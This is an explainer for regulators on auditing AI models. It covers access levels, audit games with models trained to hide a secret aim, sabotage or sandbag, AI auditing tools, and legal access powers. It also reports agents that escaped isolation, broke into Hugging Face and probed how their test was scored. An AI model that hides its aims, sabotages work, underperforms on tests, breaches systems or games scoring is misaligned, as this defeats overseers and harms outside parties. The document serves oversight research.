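Auditors describe access in levels. With black-box access, they can only send a model messages and read its replies. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Grey-box access is in between, but the term has no single meaning. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it includes some internal activity and the ability to retrain the model on new examples. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means what a business using someone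 else's model would have, such as system prompts and logs, but not the model's internals. An official who is offered grey-box access should ask the company for a list of what it includes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and the company's own test results. Without it, an auditor who doubts that a developer really tried to retrain its model can check only by repeating the training herself.

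Testers with only black-box access need just one transcript to prove that a model does something harmful. Finding no such transcript is much weaker evidence that the model never does it, because the result depends on how good the testers are at drawing the behaviour out.

### The hidden-objective audit

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested what auditors can find with different levels of access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it.

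The model's aim was to please reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during RLHF. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents in which reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to act on 47 of them. The model also began to act on the other five, which it had only read about, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would like. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

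Four teams had three days to find a model's undisclosed aim. Three teams received the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. The successful teams looked for odd habits in conversation and searched the training data for documents that might explain them. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns people can label. If a pattern seems to concern reward models, for example, a team can search the training data for documents about them.

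This is discouraging for a regulator with only an ordinary account, but one game with four teams is weak evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, it would have been the black-box team a quarter of the time. The training data also contained documents describing the preferences behind the aim, which would make a real audit much easier than usual. The teams were made up of AI researchers, so nobody knows how a regulator's lawyers and policy officers would have done with the same files.

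The teams also had a different job from most overseers. An attorney general usually knows what a chatbot does wrong and wants to find out whether the developer could stop it, but none of the teams had to judge whether Anthropic could have removed the aim.

### When more access helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access more systematically in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each auditor's size, how much of a model it could see and how many queries it could make.

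| Audit task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a program treats two groups | More queries and more computing power |
| Detect whether a developer reported the program's real answer or its answer to a different input | Access to the program's internal activity |
| Detect lies told by a language model | A first look at internal activity, with modest gains from more data and computing |

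On kinds of lie that the auditor had not met in training, seeing more of the model did not always help.

An overseer can use these results to negotiate with a developer. If she wants to know whether software treats two groups equally and the developer won't let her see inside it, she can ask for many more queries instead. More queries would be a poor substitute if she suspects the developer of faking the answers. The experiments were simulations, and two of the three used small programs far simpler than a chatbot, so they are a better guide to which questions need access than to how much access they need.

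### Audits run by AI systems

AI systems can now do part of an auditor's work. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. One AI model plays the user and invents situations, the model under test responds, and another model scores the conversation for faults such as deception or sycophancy. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A companion tool, Bloom, examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

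Such tools could help an official who knows what worries her but can't write a test for it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that writes and runs a test for a behaviour described to it. In 88% of attempts, the test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't.

Finding a fault that nobody has described is harder. Anthropic also had an AI agent investigate the model with the secret aim, using tools to search the training data and examine the model's internals. The agent found the aim in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the figure rose to 42%. If ten agents worked independently and each had a 13% chance, at least one would find the aim about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10). But someone would have to recognise the right answer among ten reports, and an official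 with little training might choose the wrong one.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI agent ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent guessed correctly 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which automatically generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools for looking inside the models did worse, partly because the agent often failed to use what they revealed.

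An attorney general would learn more from the results for individual behaviours. Just by talking to the models, the agent reliably identified those that always flattered people or tried to make users emotionally attached. It had more trouble with models that agreed with users who were wrong, which is closer to confirming a delusion. It recognised these in 17 of 64 attempts, or 41 of 64 when it could also read conversations that Petri had produced. But those conversations also caused the agent to miss faults it would otherwise have found, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

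An expert can get much more out of these tools. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, though not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. When Petri tested all five, its scores and summary reports pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because clear examples of sabotage got lost among thousands of conversations. Sam Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, read some of the highest-scoring conversations himself and classified all five models correctly within two hours. An official without his experience might have accepted the summaries.

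Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results from checking only their outputs may overstate how safe they are in ordinary use. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), even a team of specialists could not reliably tell which of five models had been trained to underperform on tests.

Making tests more realistic reduces the problem of models recognising them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that two such changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed signs of this by a median of 47%. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it built a more realistic test environment on top of Petri. But realism may depend on access. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code, a measure of how closely its conversations resembled real use rose from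 4.6% to 32.8% (*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, 2026). An outside auditor would have to get most of these materials from the developer.

The tools also make overseers newly dependent on the companies they want to check, because those companies usually supply the models that do the auditing. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to make it independent of any AI developer, but this doesn't make the models Petri runs on independent. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic used auditing models from two companies and judges from three, which makes it less likely that one company's bias decides the result. An overseer could do the same and also have people grade a sample of the conversations.

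### What the law lets overseers see

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of access. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models and require companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. It can also fine a company that refuses access or supplies inaccurate information. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have another year to comply.

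Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test a model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and appoint independent experts to do the testing. The article doesn't mention weights or training data, so a developer might dispute how much the Commission's AI Office may see. The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and its first formal requests were only for information. Someone with interactional expertise can question a written answer, but she sees only what the company chose to write.

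California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on reports from developers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these laws with the EU's as they stood in January 2026. New York has since finalised its Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | Detailed reports on the most advanced models when they go on the market | Confidential summaries of risks, without the test data behind them | Confidential summaries of risks, without the test data behind them |
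| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | Depends on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent check | The AI Office can test the model | None | None |
| Models used only inside the company | Probably covered, unless their sole purpose is scientific research | Covered, but the law leaves "extensively", a key term, undefined | Covered, but the law leaves "extensively", a key term, undefined |

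An official in either state could learn from these reports that a developer considers a risk small, but not whether its tests support that conclusion. She may be able to get the tests another way. An attorney general can subpoena them during an investigation, as 42 attorneys general did with OpenAI's records on sycophancy. Federal buyers could make access a condition of purchase, though current policy discourages them from asking for weights.

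The gap is widest for models that companies use only internally. These models may have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's code and data. They have no outside users to complain about them, and journalists can't compare them with a rival's product by giving both the same prompts, so most outward signs of a company's unwillingness are missing too. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators can't independently discover which internal models exist. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, would let federal officials request code, data and weights, but they could enforce the act only when a company releases a system, and they would first have to know which company to ask.

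The EU's rules cover more of what companies do internally, but under them too, the developer decides when an internal model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Under the American state rules, a developer sends a summary every three months, and the model may change several times in between.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53 because that law covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and only when they happen outside an evaluation.

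OpenAI let outsiders investigate for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

| What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Direct access to data in OpenAI's systems |
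| About 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions | The ability to question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| In-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Freedom to investigate beyond seven agreed questions |
| Free use of an OpenAI model for analysis | Full control of the published report, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |

This was enough to establish that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers.

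Noticing what was missing took some skill. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, the company provided 1,196 records from a broader search. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to a record. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A lawyer with no training in statistics could understand this check but might not have thought of it.

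The seven questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies would succeed. An overseer would need to know such things to judge a claim that OpenAI could not have prevented the attack. METR thinks a full investigation that includes root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

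Nobody could have read all the evidence in the time available. Many of the records were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process). If each were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would take 100 hours to read one record and about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they tended to describe the attackers too charitably.

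GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found no case of the model misleading investigators but said it could not rule this out. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. A small public office might struggle to afford such an investigation without the developer's help.

METR took no other payment. But it acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns influenced some drafting decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety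 Board has after a plane crash, with a law requiring it if necessary. A legal right of access would give investigators less reason to worry about being invited back.

### An experiment with known faults

Specialists carried out all the successful human audits described here, so those audits don't show how much skill an overseer's own staff would need. A regulator could find out at low cost with AuditBench, whose models and tools are public. It could recruit three kinds of team: officials without technical training, similar officials with AI auditing tools, and specialists with the same tools. Each team would examine twenty models, some of them faultless, so that no team could score well by suspecting every model. Half the teams of each kind would have black-box access, and the other half would also get the weights and training data.

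If officials with the tools did nearly as well as the specialists, a public body could manage with fewer engineers. If only specialists with training data succeeded, a legal right to that data would matter more than better software. The result might overstate how well people would find faults in practice, because faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that appear by accident.

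The experiment should also include claims that a problem can't be fixed. Researchers could prepare several models that flatter users and spend a month trying to fix each one. They would find an easy fix for some and no fix for others. Each team would then receive a letter in which an invented developer claims that nothing could be done. Some teams would see only the model's replies as evidence, and others would see the records of failed attempts. This would show which records help each kind of team distinguish the models that researchers could fix from those they couldn't.

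### The expertise that oversight requires

No single specialist can do all the work in these cases. The table lists the main kinds of expertise, with the attorneys general's complaint about flattering chatbots as the example. The last column is a judgement based on how often an overseer needs each skill and how easily she could bring in someone who has it.

| Expertise | Question it answers | Access needed | In house? |
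|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineering | How often does the chatbot confirm delusions, and does a new system prompt reduce this? | Black-box, plus the ability to change the system prompt | Yes for a regulator that tests regularly; smaller offices can share a team |
| Model internals | Does the model have an aim that its replies don't reveal? | Weights, internal activity and preferably training data | No, except at a national testing body |
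| Statistics | Is a difference between two results real, and does the sample represent ordinary use? | Test results and a random sample of real conversations | Yes, though part-time may be enough |
| Document forensics | What did the developer try, when, and who knew? | Logs, training records and internal messages | Partly; outside specialists can help with large cases |
| The affected field, such as psychiatry or child development | Which replies harm people, and would the proposed fix harm others? | Conversations, with users' identities removed | No |
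| Law | What can the overseer demand, and what must it prove? | The developer's claims, contracts and published promises | Yes |
| Ethics | Which harms and restrictions are acceptable? | An accurate list of the options and their effects | Outsiders can advise, but the overseer must answer for the decision |

An overseer needs some of these skills before hiring outside experts. METR's investigators had to know that a sample of 285 records might mislead them before they could ask for more. Someone on the overseer's staff must be able to notice that kind of gap, write questions for an expert and tell whether the expert has answered them. An evaluation engineer or a statistician could do this without being able to examine a model's internals.

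Specialists in model internals are scarce, but most overseers would rarely need one. If a developer says that its model hides what it has learned, or that removing one behavior would damage another, an overseer could borrow a specialist from a national institute or a university. The overseer should ask who else pays the specialist, in case there is a conflict of interest.

Regulators and ethics boards can most easily borrow expertise in the affected field, because most psychiatrists and paediatricians don't work for AI companies. These experts should see actual conversations as well as failure rates. A psychiatrist might notice that a reply encourages a patient to stop taking medication even though it contains no false statements, something an engineer's test could easily miss.
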